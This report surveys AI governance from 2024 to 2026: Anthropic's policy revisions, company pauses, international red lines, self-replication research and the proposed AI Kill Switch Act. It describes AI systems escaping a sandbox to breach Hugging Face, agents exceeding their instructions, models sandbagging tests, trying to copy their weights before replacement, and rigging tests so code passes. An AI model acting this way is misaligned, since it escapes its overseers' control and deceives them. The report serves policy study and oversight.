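
Anthropic said its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

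Anthropic's other main argument was that if one company paused while the rest carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that governments had been slow to act and that it could not meet some of the higher standards alone. RAND had described its top level of security as "currently not possible".

Williams and Freund also report the justification that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit it had reached a threshold, since admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. Events that month suggest why this mattered. On 10 February Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It also wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on judgments more subjective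 than it would like. Two weeks later, with a model approaching that threshold, version 3.0 removed it and kept only a higher one. Anthropic had by then promised to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its more capable models, so it did not simply ignore the problem.

Critics mainly object that governments would probably pay attention if a leading company stopped work because its model was too dangerous, but can more easily ignore a long report describing the risk as high and then justifying a release. Williams and Freund make this argument, and fear other companies that copied the original policy will now weaken theirs too. They also argue that if competition is the real problem, Anthropic should have pushed harder for regulation. Some of the anger was about trust, because many people had understood the pledge as binding and Anthropic had not corrected them. In November 2026 the Center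 for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and its organisers cited the dropped pledge, The Next Web reported that month.

Williams and Freund nevertheless ended up with a more favourable view than they started with. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred that it say honestly what it would do rather than make a promise it might break.

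Anthropic has since revised the policy four times. Version 3.1, in April, stated that the company could pause whenever it saw fit, which it could already do, and did not commit it to pausing. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of Risk Reports. Version 3.3, in May, changed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Previously, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help a capable team cause damage "far beyond" that of Covid-19. Now it must be able to replace a scarce world-class specialist, but the damage need only be comparable to that of Covid-19.

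Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, redefined the threshold for automating AI research. The threshold is met if a model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a major cause. In Anthropic's example, models normally improve ninefold a year, threefold from more computing and threefold from better methods, so doubling the speed would mean an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9) in one year. This definition is more precise than "dramatic acceleration", but the company might confirm that the threshold had been met only once the acceleration was under way. Version 3.4 was still current on 2 December 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), and it still includes an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

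### Whether any company has stopped

Companies have often added safeguards when a model approached a threshold, and have sometimes delayed releases. They have much more rarely stopped work on a model because of a threshold.

| Date | Company | What it did | Role of a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards | Could not rule out that the model had crossed one |
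| April 2026 | Anthropic | Gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations | None |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Paused some work on its Astra model | Could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Paused training of its most advanced models | None reported; followed unauthorised actions by AI agents |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | None reported; the model fell short on safety |
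| November 2026 | Anthropic | Delayed training its next model | None reported |

In 2025, the if-then commitment worked without a pause. Anthropic had the ASL-3 safeguards ready, so it could release the model. But eight days before the release, it had changed the policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, which made the standard easier to meet.

Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company said its scaling policy had not required the restriction. Version 3.0 of the policy had dropped its references to cyber operations two months earlier, so the thresholds no longer covered this danger.

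OpenAI came closest to a pause triggered by a threshold. On 7 August 2026 it said it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its model Astra, and that it was pausing some work and slowing the model's development (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). Its 2025 framework required a halt to further development if a model reached Critical. OpenAI had found only preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached that level, so a partial pause was arguably a cautious reading of its rules.

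OpenAI paused the work after a security failure, so the threshold may not have been enough to stop it by itself. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cites both the evidence about Astra and an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The same day, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had also begun rewriting the framework.

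In September OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without permission. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Only OpenAI could judge whether it had met that condition. A few days later it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). By mid-November the research group Epoch AI was testing a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

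On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would not begin training its next model until at least January. Amodei called the decision proactive and said no security incident had prompted it (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Anthropic wanted time to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment, meaning how reliably they do what people intend. It was also moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

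Earlier that month, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, said that Anthropic had activated part of its scaling policy. Neither Lotz nor Nolan connects the activation with the delay.

These pauses weaken the argument that a company cannot afford to stop alone. OpenAI halted training in September without waiting for Anthropic, and Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning it announced its delay. But the pauses were short, and investors might react differently to one lasting a year. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely.

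Amodei also announced that after training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to improve later models. This new limit is much easier to measure than a capability threshold because anyone inside the company can count the days, although Anthropic decides which models qualify. He wants a similar wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for the whole industry.

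### What METR could check

Anthropic replaced its pledge with disclosure, so much depends on whether outsiders can test what it discloses. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. The report's reasons include that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that serious hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company's precautions would probably prevent much of the harm.

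METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, assessed that argument in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026. Its best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

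METR's agreement is therefore likely to expire as the models improve. The review still shows that outside scrutiny can work. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

That access depends largely on Anthropic. Version 3.0 requires an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, and its officers, board or trust decide whether the omissions are serious enough. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but nobody can reliably measure whether a model is misaligned. METR could therefore find gaps in Anthropic's argument but could not establish that the models were safe. It also had no power to stop Anthropic from training or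 releasing a model.

### Two lines the Pentagon would not accept

On the day Anthropic published version 3.0, Amodei was at the Pentagon defending the company's refusal to let the American military use Claude for mass surveillance of people in the United States or to power fully autonomous weapons.

Claude was already running on the military's classified networks, and in July 2025 Anthropic had won a defence contract worth up to $200 million. In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. At the meeting on 24 February he gave Anthropic until that Friday to accept. Officials threatened to declare the company a "supply chain risk" or to force it to comply under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry.

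The Pentagon said it had no interest in either use, and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. It objected to a private company deciding what the armed forces could lawfully do. In a public statement on 26 February, Amodei replied that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though such weapons might one day be necessary. He argued that the law had not caught up with AI's ability to combine scattered, legally purchased data into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He also noted that the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential.

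Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation the same day, and the company received formal notice on 4 March. The designation is meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage American systems. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the department had relied on two statutes.

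The government argued in court that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation if it thought the military had breached one of its limits. Anthropic answered that it had no such access and no remote kill switch on the classified networks. That is a good defence against a charge of sabotage, but it also means the company would have struggled to detect such a breach, let alone stop it.

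On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, suspended Trump's order and one of the designations. She called the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", meaning punishment for constitutionally protected speech, and said the department could simply have stopped using Claude. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case, and scheduled a hearing for May. It gave more weight to the military's control over its technology in wartime than to one company's financial losses. The Pentagon could therefore keep Anthropic out of its contracts, while other agencies were free to use Claude.

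OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks within hours of Trump's order. The contract allows use for "all lawful purposes", but bars the department from using OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". After criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. xAI had already accepted the "lawful use" terms. The Information reported in April that Google had signed a similar deal, which included wording against both uses but gave Google no right to veto lawful military decisions.

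OpenAI's limit on weapons is weaker than Anthropic's because it applies only where another rule already requires human control. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve each attack, and the treaty talks in Geneva have produced no binding rule. OpenAI says its contract refers to the law and policy in force when it signed, so a later change to the directive would not loosen the limit. It also keeps its models on cloud servers, where its staff and filters can check for misuse, and does not install them on weapons. If those arrangements work as described, OpenAI has a better chance of noticing a breach than Anthropic had, although it has committed to prohibiting fewer uses.

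## International red lines for AI, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI could each set limits only for their own models, but in March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists proposed limits for every developer. They met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings where researchers from rival countries look for common ground. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five red lines. Its signatories include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, and Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

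| Red line | In plain terms | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | No system should be able to copy or improve itself, or build one at least as capable, without a person's explicit approval and help | How much help is enough |
| Power-seeking | No system should act to gain undue power or influence | What is "undue" |
| Weapons | No system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction | Whether to compare it with a textbook, a search engine or an expert |
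| Cyberattacks | No system should be able to carry out, by itself, an attack that causes serious financial loss or similar harm | How large a loss is serious |
| Deception | No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines | How often is "consistently" |

A system could breach the lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception just by being able to do these things, but it would breach the line on power-seeking only by acting to gain power.

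The ban on deception protects the other four, because a model that hid an ability during a test would appear to comply. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that some models can deliberately do badly on tests when told to. The institute, a government body that tests AI models, also searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests for signs of models doing this unprompted, and found none. It looked for stated intentions in the models' written reasoning, so it could have missed a model that did not write its intentions down.

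Power-seeking is especially hard to define. A system may ask for more computing power to finish a job, and its user may want it to. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, suggests forbidding actions that give a system a "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". That wording might also cover an assistant that installs a useful program. According to the article, self-replication is easier to define because copying involves identifiable actions and a clear result.

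The Beijing signatories wanted governments to register AI models and training runs above set levels of computing power or ability. Countries would have to meet a global standard, confirmed by an international audit, to sell in world markets. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross a red line. The statement had no legal force, but the scientists presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads, and the officials responded enthusiastically, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

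The OECD article concedes that the developers of many current language models probably could not prove compliance, so a strict rule that puts the burden of proof on them might keep those models off the market. It accepts this result and compares the rule to nuclear regulation, which requires an operator to show that an accident is extremely unlikely before starting a reactor. But nobody can estimate how often a language model will fail as reliably as engineers can for a reactor.

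### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

On 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, campaigners published the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the campaign. More than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations had signed by the launch, and the totals later passed 300 people and 90 organisations. The signatories include 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, signed as individuals, but their companies did not sign.

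The signatories asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The campaign does not endorse particular lines, but it gives examples. Some restrict what people may do with AI. They would ban letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons or kill without meaningful human control, and using it for mass surveillance, social scoring, child sexual abuse material or the manipulation of whole populations. They would also bar AI systems from posing as humans.

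Other examples restrict the systems themselves. They would bar developers from releasing, without controls, hacking agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure, and from deploying systems that help people make weapons of mass destruction. They would also bar developers from building systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without authorisation, or systems that people could not shut down immediately if they lost control of them.

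The campaigners argue that rival governments can at least agree on red lines, since none of them wants a disaster that crosses borders. They cite earlier treaties as evidence, including the Biological Weapons Convention, although the Soviet Union secretly violated it for years. They propose an international body, modelled on the UN's nuclear inspectorate, to check that AI systems comply.

Within six months of the launch, the campaign held six workshops in five countries. It reports that the same six areas came up at every one:

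- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- offensive hacking;
- lethal autonomous weapons;
- mass manipulation;
- children's safety.

Areas of concern are easier to agree on than the wording of a ban. A London workshop brought together 76 experts from 16 countries. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) notes that the red lines discussed there "do not represent full consensus among participants". The campaign says the six areas emerged independently, but it convened all the workshops, so the overlap is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds.

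### Whether AI systems can already copy themselves

Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about whether AI systems have already crossed the red line on self-replication, even though it should be one of the easier lines to apply, because the test is whether a copy runs.

In December 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI systems had crossed the red line of self-replication. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) counted a trial as a success if an AI system started a separate, working copy of itself without human help. A system built on a model from Alibaba succeeded in nine of ten trials, and one built on a model from Meta succeeded in five of ten. In one failed trial, the system shut down the program it was running on. Neither model was among the most capable at the time, and OpenAI and Google had reported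 that their own models could not self-replicate.

The copy could be on the same machine as the original, and the researchers had told the system to replicate. The Fudan follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), calls this the "literal definition" of self-replication. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires the system to put a complete copy of itself on other machines without human supervision.

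The UK AI Security Institute tests more broadly for whether a system could spread by itself, which would require it to obtain money and computers, get hold of the model's weights, set up the copy and keep it running for a long time. In a study of five leading models, the institute found that they could do many parts of this but were not yet a credible threat. On 11 of its tests, the best success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025. Models were better at obtaining resources than at keeping a copy running, and the institute thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

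A system can be fairly good at every stage and still usually fail. A system that succeeded 60% of the time at each of four independent stages would complete all four only about 13% of the time. But if nobody noticed its failures and it could try ten times, it would have about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once.

By May 2026 models could complete the copying from start to finish in a laboratory. Air, Volkov and colleagues reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) that several models, when told to, set up working AI systems on other machines that the researchers had deliberately left vulnerable. Excluding refusals, the success rate was 6% for an Anthropic model released in May 2025 and 81% for one released in February 2026. Anthropic's models had no access to their own weights, so they copied a freely available model instead, which may or may not count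 as self-replication depending on the definition. The freely available models copied themselves in up to a third of the attempts they did not refuse.

| Definition | What has to happen | Whether a system has done it |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, 2024 | A system starts a separate working copy of itself, possibly on the same machine | Yes, in 2024 |
| *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, 2026 | A system puts a complete copy on other machines without supervision | Yes, in laboratory tests |
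| UK AI Security Institute, 2025 | A system obtains resources and weights, sets up the copy and keeps it running for a long time | Only in parts |
| Beijing statement, 2024 | A system is able to copy itself without a person's approval and help | Disputed |

The Beijing wording is disputed partly because, in the tests at Fudan and those by Air and colleagues, a person told the system to copy itself. On one reading, that instruction counts as approval, so no system crossed the line. On another, the line forbids the ability to copy without approval, and a system that can copy itself when told to could also do so unasked.

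There is less evidence on whether systems try to copy themselves unasked. The British institute had seen no model do so spontaneously by December 2025. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Meinke and colleagues in which models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), models managed a computer service either under heavy demand, which they could legitimately meet by copying themselves, or under threat of termination. Many never succeeded in copying themselves when threatened with termination. These experiments gave the models a reason to make copies, so they do not show how often a model would do so in ordinary use.

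Reviewers have been cautious. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described the abilities relevant to loss of control as rudimentary, and said that models showing them in laboratories usually failed in basic ways or were detected. In October 2026 Uuk, Koivula and colleagues rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, because the Fudan follow-up and the British tests pointed in opposite directions. Their review covered models available up to mid-2025, so it did not include the stronger results of May 2026. They also doubt that researchers could responsibly run a fully realistic test of the most dangerous abilities.

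By 2026, several models could copy themselves in a laboratory, which crosses the Beijing red line under its stricter reading. None of these studies observed a system spreading across the internet against its operators' wishes. The Beijing signatories had not appointed anyone to decide which reading applied, so the Fudan announcement did not oblige anyone to act.

AI companies gave replication less weight in their own policies. Air and colleagues recount that Anthropic first treated it as a trigger for stronger safeguards, reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release. The companies may have decided that other abilities are more dangerous, but they made these changes while models were getting much better at replication.

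### What AI researchers think of red lines

The Beijing line on replication also covers systems that improve themselves. Field, Douglas and Krueger asked 25 researchers about this danger in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest were in other companies or non-profits. Twenty of the 25 considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, because each generation of systems could speed up the creation of the next.

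They were nevertheless split on whether red lines were a good way to deal with it, but almost all favoured more transparency. The sample is small and not random. The interviewers invited 182 people, some through professional contacts, and 25 took part.

One of the three obstacles the researchers named was verification and enforcement. An employee of a leading company expected getting people to verify their compliance to be "a nightmare", and others thought enforcement would require unjustifiable surveillance. It is also unclear what counts as self-improvement, since ordinary programming tools already make software faster automatically.

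Timing and competition were also concerns. A red line drawn too early could block useful research, and one drawn too late would not prevent the danger. One participant expected that any threshold set now would look "pretty silly" in hindsight. A former employee of a leading company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A fixed rule cannot allow for circumstances, but it also leaves no room to argue for an exception.

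The remaining obstacle was what Field and colleagues call the specification problem: a more precise threshold tends to track the real danger less well.

### The specification problem

If a treaty simply banned AI systems from improving themselves faster than people can follow, inspectors would have no way to test for this, and every developer could deny that its system qualified. The drafters could instead, for example, choose 100 AI research tasks and ban any system that can complete more than 60 of them.

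Inspectors can now detect a breach, but the number of tasks a system completes may not reflect how dangerous it is. One system might complete 70 tasks using known methods but be unable to invent anything new. Another might complete only 50, including the few that matter most for building a better successor. The treaty would ban the first system and allow the second. As a forecaster told the interviewers, the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk it stands for.

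Every bright line has this fault to some degree, as a speed limit does on an icy road. The fault is worse for AI because how a test score relates to danger can change with each new model or training method, whereas a car's stopping distance at 30 miles an hour changes little from year to year. Developers could also get around the limit by training a system to complete only 59 tasks, or by dividing the work between two systems that each stay below it.

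The dispute over self-replication shows how hard it is to define a red line that is both easy to check and closely tied to the danger. The Fudan definition was so concrete that two middling models met it in 2024 with no apparent harm. A ban on uncontrolled spread across the internet would match the danger much better, but inspectors could confirm a breach only after the copies had begun to spread.

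The OECD article proposes that drafters start with behaviour that is clearly acceptable and behaviour that is clearly not, then narrow the grey area between them by studying particular cases. This could work, but rival governments would have to trust whoever decides the cases. Governments could also use several tests and revise them every year, though each revision would reopen the negotiations. Schelling thought that adversaries who cannot negotiate fully need limits that differ in kind from the alternatives. In the tests, whether a system had self-replicated depended on which copy it made, on which machine and with how much help, so "no self-replication" is less clearly such a limit than it sounds.

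Several sceptics of red lines preferred to require companies to report how far they have automated their research. Reporting works better when developments are unexpected, because nobody has to guess the right threshold in advance, but it does not specify when a company must stop.

### UN and US–China talks in 2026

The campaign behind the Global Call proposed several steps for 2026. UN scientists could describe verifiable red lines, governments could endorse some at a summit in India in February, and a UN meeting in July could define more. By December, the General Assembly could consider a resolution inviting negotiations, or a group of willing countries could launch them. Even if all this had happened, governments would only have been starting to negotiate by the Call's deadline for enforceable limits.

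Johnson reports in *From AI to ‘killer robots’* that the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, warned in June that AI might do catastrophic damage, either through human misuse or by acting on its own. The warning is a reason to set red lines, but it does not help governments decide where to draw them.

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for priority to be given to children's safety and human rights, wider access to AI for developing countries, and data centres that run on renewable energy. His proposed pledge on child safety comes closest to a bright line, since it would bar companies from letting their AI generate sexual images of children. It would also require a system to stop if a child using it seems distressed, and to put the child in touch with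 a person who can help. Distress would be difficult to define as a trigger, and the pledge would bind only those who make it. The next Dialogue is in May 2027, about five months after the Call's deadline.

At the General Assembly in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

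A global limit would achieve little without the United States and China, where the leading developers are based. Trump and Xi discussed AI, including its military use, when they met in Shenzhen in November. Trump rejected global regulation and warned that rules could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Trump also said that the two had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Joint guardrails are compatible with Trump's rejection of global regulation, because two governments can agree on limits without accepting a global regulator. But until the two governments describe the guardrails, nobody can tell whether either is following them.

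On 23 November, Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres urged governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible, independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He suggested they start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, as reported in The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Shared tests would help governments detect a breach of a red line, but these starting points include no prohibitions.

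Barbadian prime minister Mia Mottley said participants had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. According to Xinhua, the summit's call to action was for governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries. The immediate problem for many of the countries represented was that they lacked the computers and specialists to test AI systems at all.

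### The end-of-2026 deadline

Governments are not meeting the Global Call's deadline, as in early December 2026 they have no international agreement on enforceable red lines for AI in general. Less than six weeks before the deadline, Guterres was still asking them to begin discussions, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He proposed taking a year to develop a framework, which runs until November 2027, but he leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue it.

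Work on some of the Call's examples continues separately. The experts on autonomous weapons have until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument, which may not be binding, and the EU has banned several uses of AI in its own market. The clearest limit on AI that the United States and China have both accepted is still their 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons, made ten months before the campaign began.

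## Powers to shut down AI systems, 2024 to 2026

SB 1047, a bill that California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Like all the international proposals, it would not have given a named official the power to switch off a dangerous AI system.

### California's first attempt

In its final form, SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, at a computing cost of over $100 million. Before training one, a developer had to be able to shut it down fully and promptly. A full shutdown meant halting the training, the model and any modified versions that the developer controlled. The developer also had to write down in advance when it would shut the model down, and consider whether a sudden stop might disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies that rented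 out large computing clusters needed a similar ability to cut off a customer's models.

The bill would have required the shutdown switch but let each developer choose the condition for shutting down its system. State officials could have sued over a violation but could not have ordered a shutdown themselves.

The shutdown requirement was hardest to apply to open models, whose weights anyone can download. An early version of the bill defined a full shutdown as covering all copies of a model, which no developer of an open model could guarantee. Wiener narrowed the definition to copies the developer controlled. Developers could then comply, but the copies that would be hardest to stop were exempt. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li still objected that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that somebody might switch off.

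Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly to its focus on the largest and most expensive models, arguing that smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He wrote that regulating only the large ones could give the public "a false sense of security".

A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that Wiener had also written. It dropped the shutdown duty but kept the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold, whistleblower protection and the duty to report serious incidents. It also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their safety frameworks. Developers must report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which has no power to stop a model, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

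Most incidents that developers must report involve actual harm, such as death or injury. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, California's and New York's laws also cover a model that deceives its developer to evade controls. By October 2026 Illinois also had a frontier-model law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as dealing with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

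### How export controls stopped two models

In June 2026 the federal government blocked access to two leading new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without any law on AI shutdowns. The Commerce Department placed export controls on them, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. Anthropic said the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the safeguards bypassed, the model would find security flaws in software and demonstrate how to exploit them.

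The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic said it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". It therefore suspended access to the models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month, and Anthropic restored access.

The episode is good evidence that a company can withdraw a model from all its customers when a government insists. But export law was designed to restrict who may receive a technology, so it gave officials no direct way to order Anthropic to fix the safeguards or to disable only the model's hacking ability. No one had published a trigger in advance either, so other developers could not tell what would lead to the same order against them.

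### The Hugging Face breach

In mid-July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The agent was running on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. OpenAI said it had been testing how well its models could hack, and had prompted them to pursue "advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". The models escaped the closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Goli Mahdavi, a lawyer quoted in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), described hundreds of agents coordinating to get around security controls.

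Legislators had discussed such a loss of control as a future possibility, and now they had an actual case with a named victim. On 23 July Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Lieu's office cited the breach and the June controls as reasons for the bill in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). But the sponsor's copy of the bill is stamped 13 July, so the drafters had probably finished most of the text before the breach became public.

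Pressure grew over the summer as more incidents came to light. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, wrote of developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents" in a post on 13 September, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). He wanted independent monitors inside the companies. Three days later, a coalition ranging from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies asked the Senate for binding safety standards set by the government, in a letter published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition argued that voluntary transparency let companies decide how much to disclose.

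### The AI Kill Switch Act, clause by clause

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), U.S. House bill H.R. 9917, covers AI systems whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing at American cloud prices, the same sum as in SB 1047. A company has to comply if it operates such a system, makes it available to others through an online service, and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts personal, academic and non-commercial services.

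The secretary of homeland security would revise these definitions every year through CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Yearly revisions would help because, as computing gets cheaper, increasingly capable models can fall below any fixed cost threshold.

Companies would need the technical ability to do four things:

- stop the system from producing output;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use;
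- shut the system down.

When writing the detailed rules, the secretary must consider requiring a graduated response but does not have to require one. A company might first slow the system, then disable a dangerous ability, then suspend the system and finally shut it down. It might also move customers to a backup or an earlier version so that a hospital, for example, could keep working.

The secretary's emergency power depends on a "covered incident", of which there are four kinds:

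- **Resisting shutdown:** the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- **Serious harm:** the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- **Concealment:** the system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- **Loss of control:** the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

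Only the second kind is close to a bright line, because an investigator can count deaths and estimate damage. The fourth could cover a great deal. A coding assistant that alters a test to make its faulty program pass is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, and models have done this often. The secretary's response must be "proportionate", so a shutdown over a rigged test is unlikely, but the definition would not rule one out.

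A company must report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. The secretary can order any of the four actions after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence and determining that an incident "has occurred". The company must comply as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, warn users and confirm that it has complied. The secretary must then verify compliance, by inspection if necessary, and report to Congress.

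A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force while the request is pending. The secretary has five days to answer, and a request left unanswered counts as refused. The company also has 60 days from the order to seek review by a federal appeals court in Washington.

The bill allows fines of up to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for disobeying an order. The larger fine would reach $500 million in 25 days, so the smallest companies covered could not defy an order for long. But a company earning $50 billion a year from its models takes in about $137 million a day and could treat the fine as an expense. A court order, which the bill lets the attorney general seek, would be more effective against such a company.

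Another clause excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a faulty reporting form, but a company whose shutdown mechanism fails during an emergency might also call that failure a technical defect. The bill does not require drills that would reveal the fault beforehand.

### Would it have applied to the breach?

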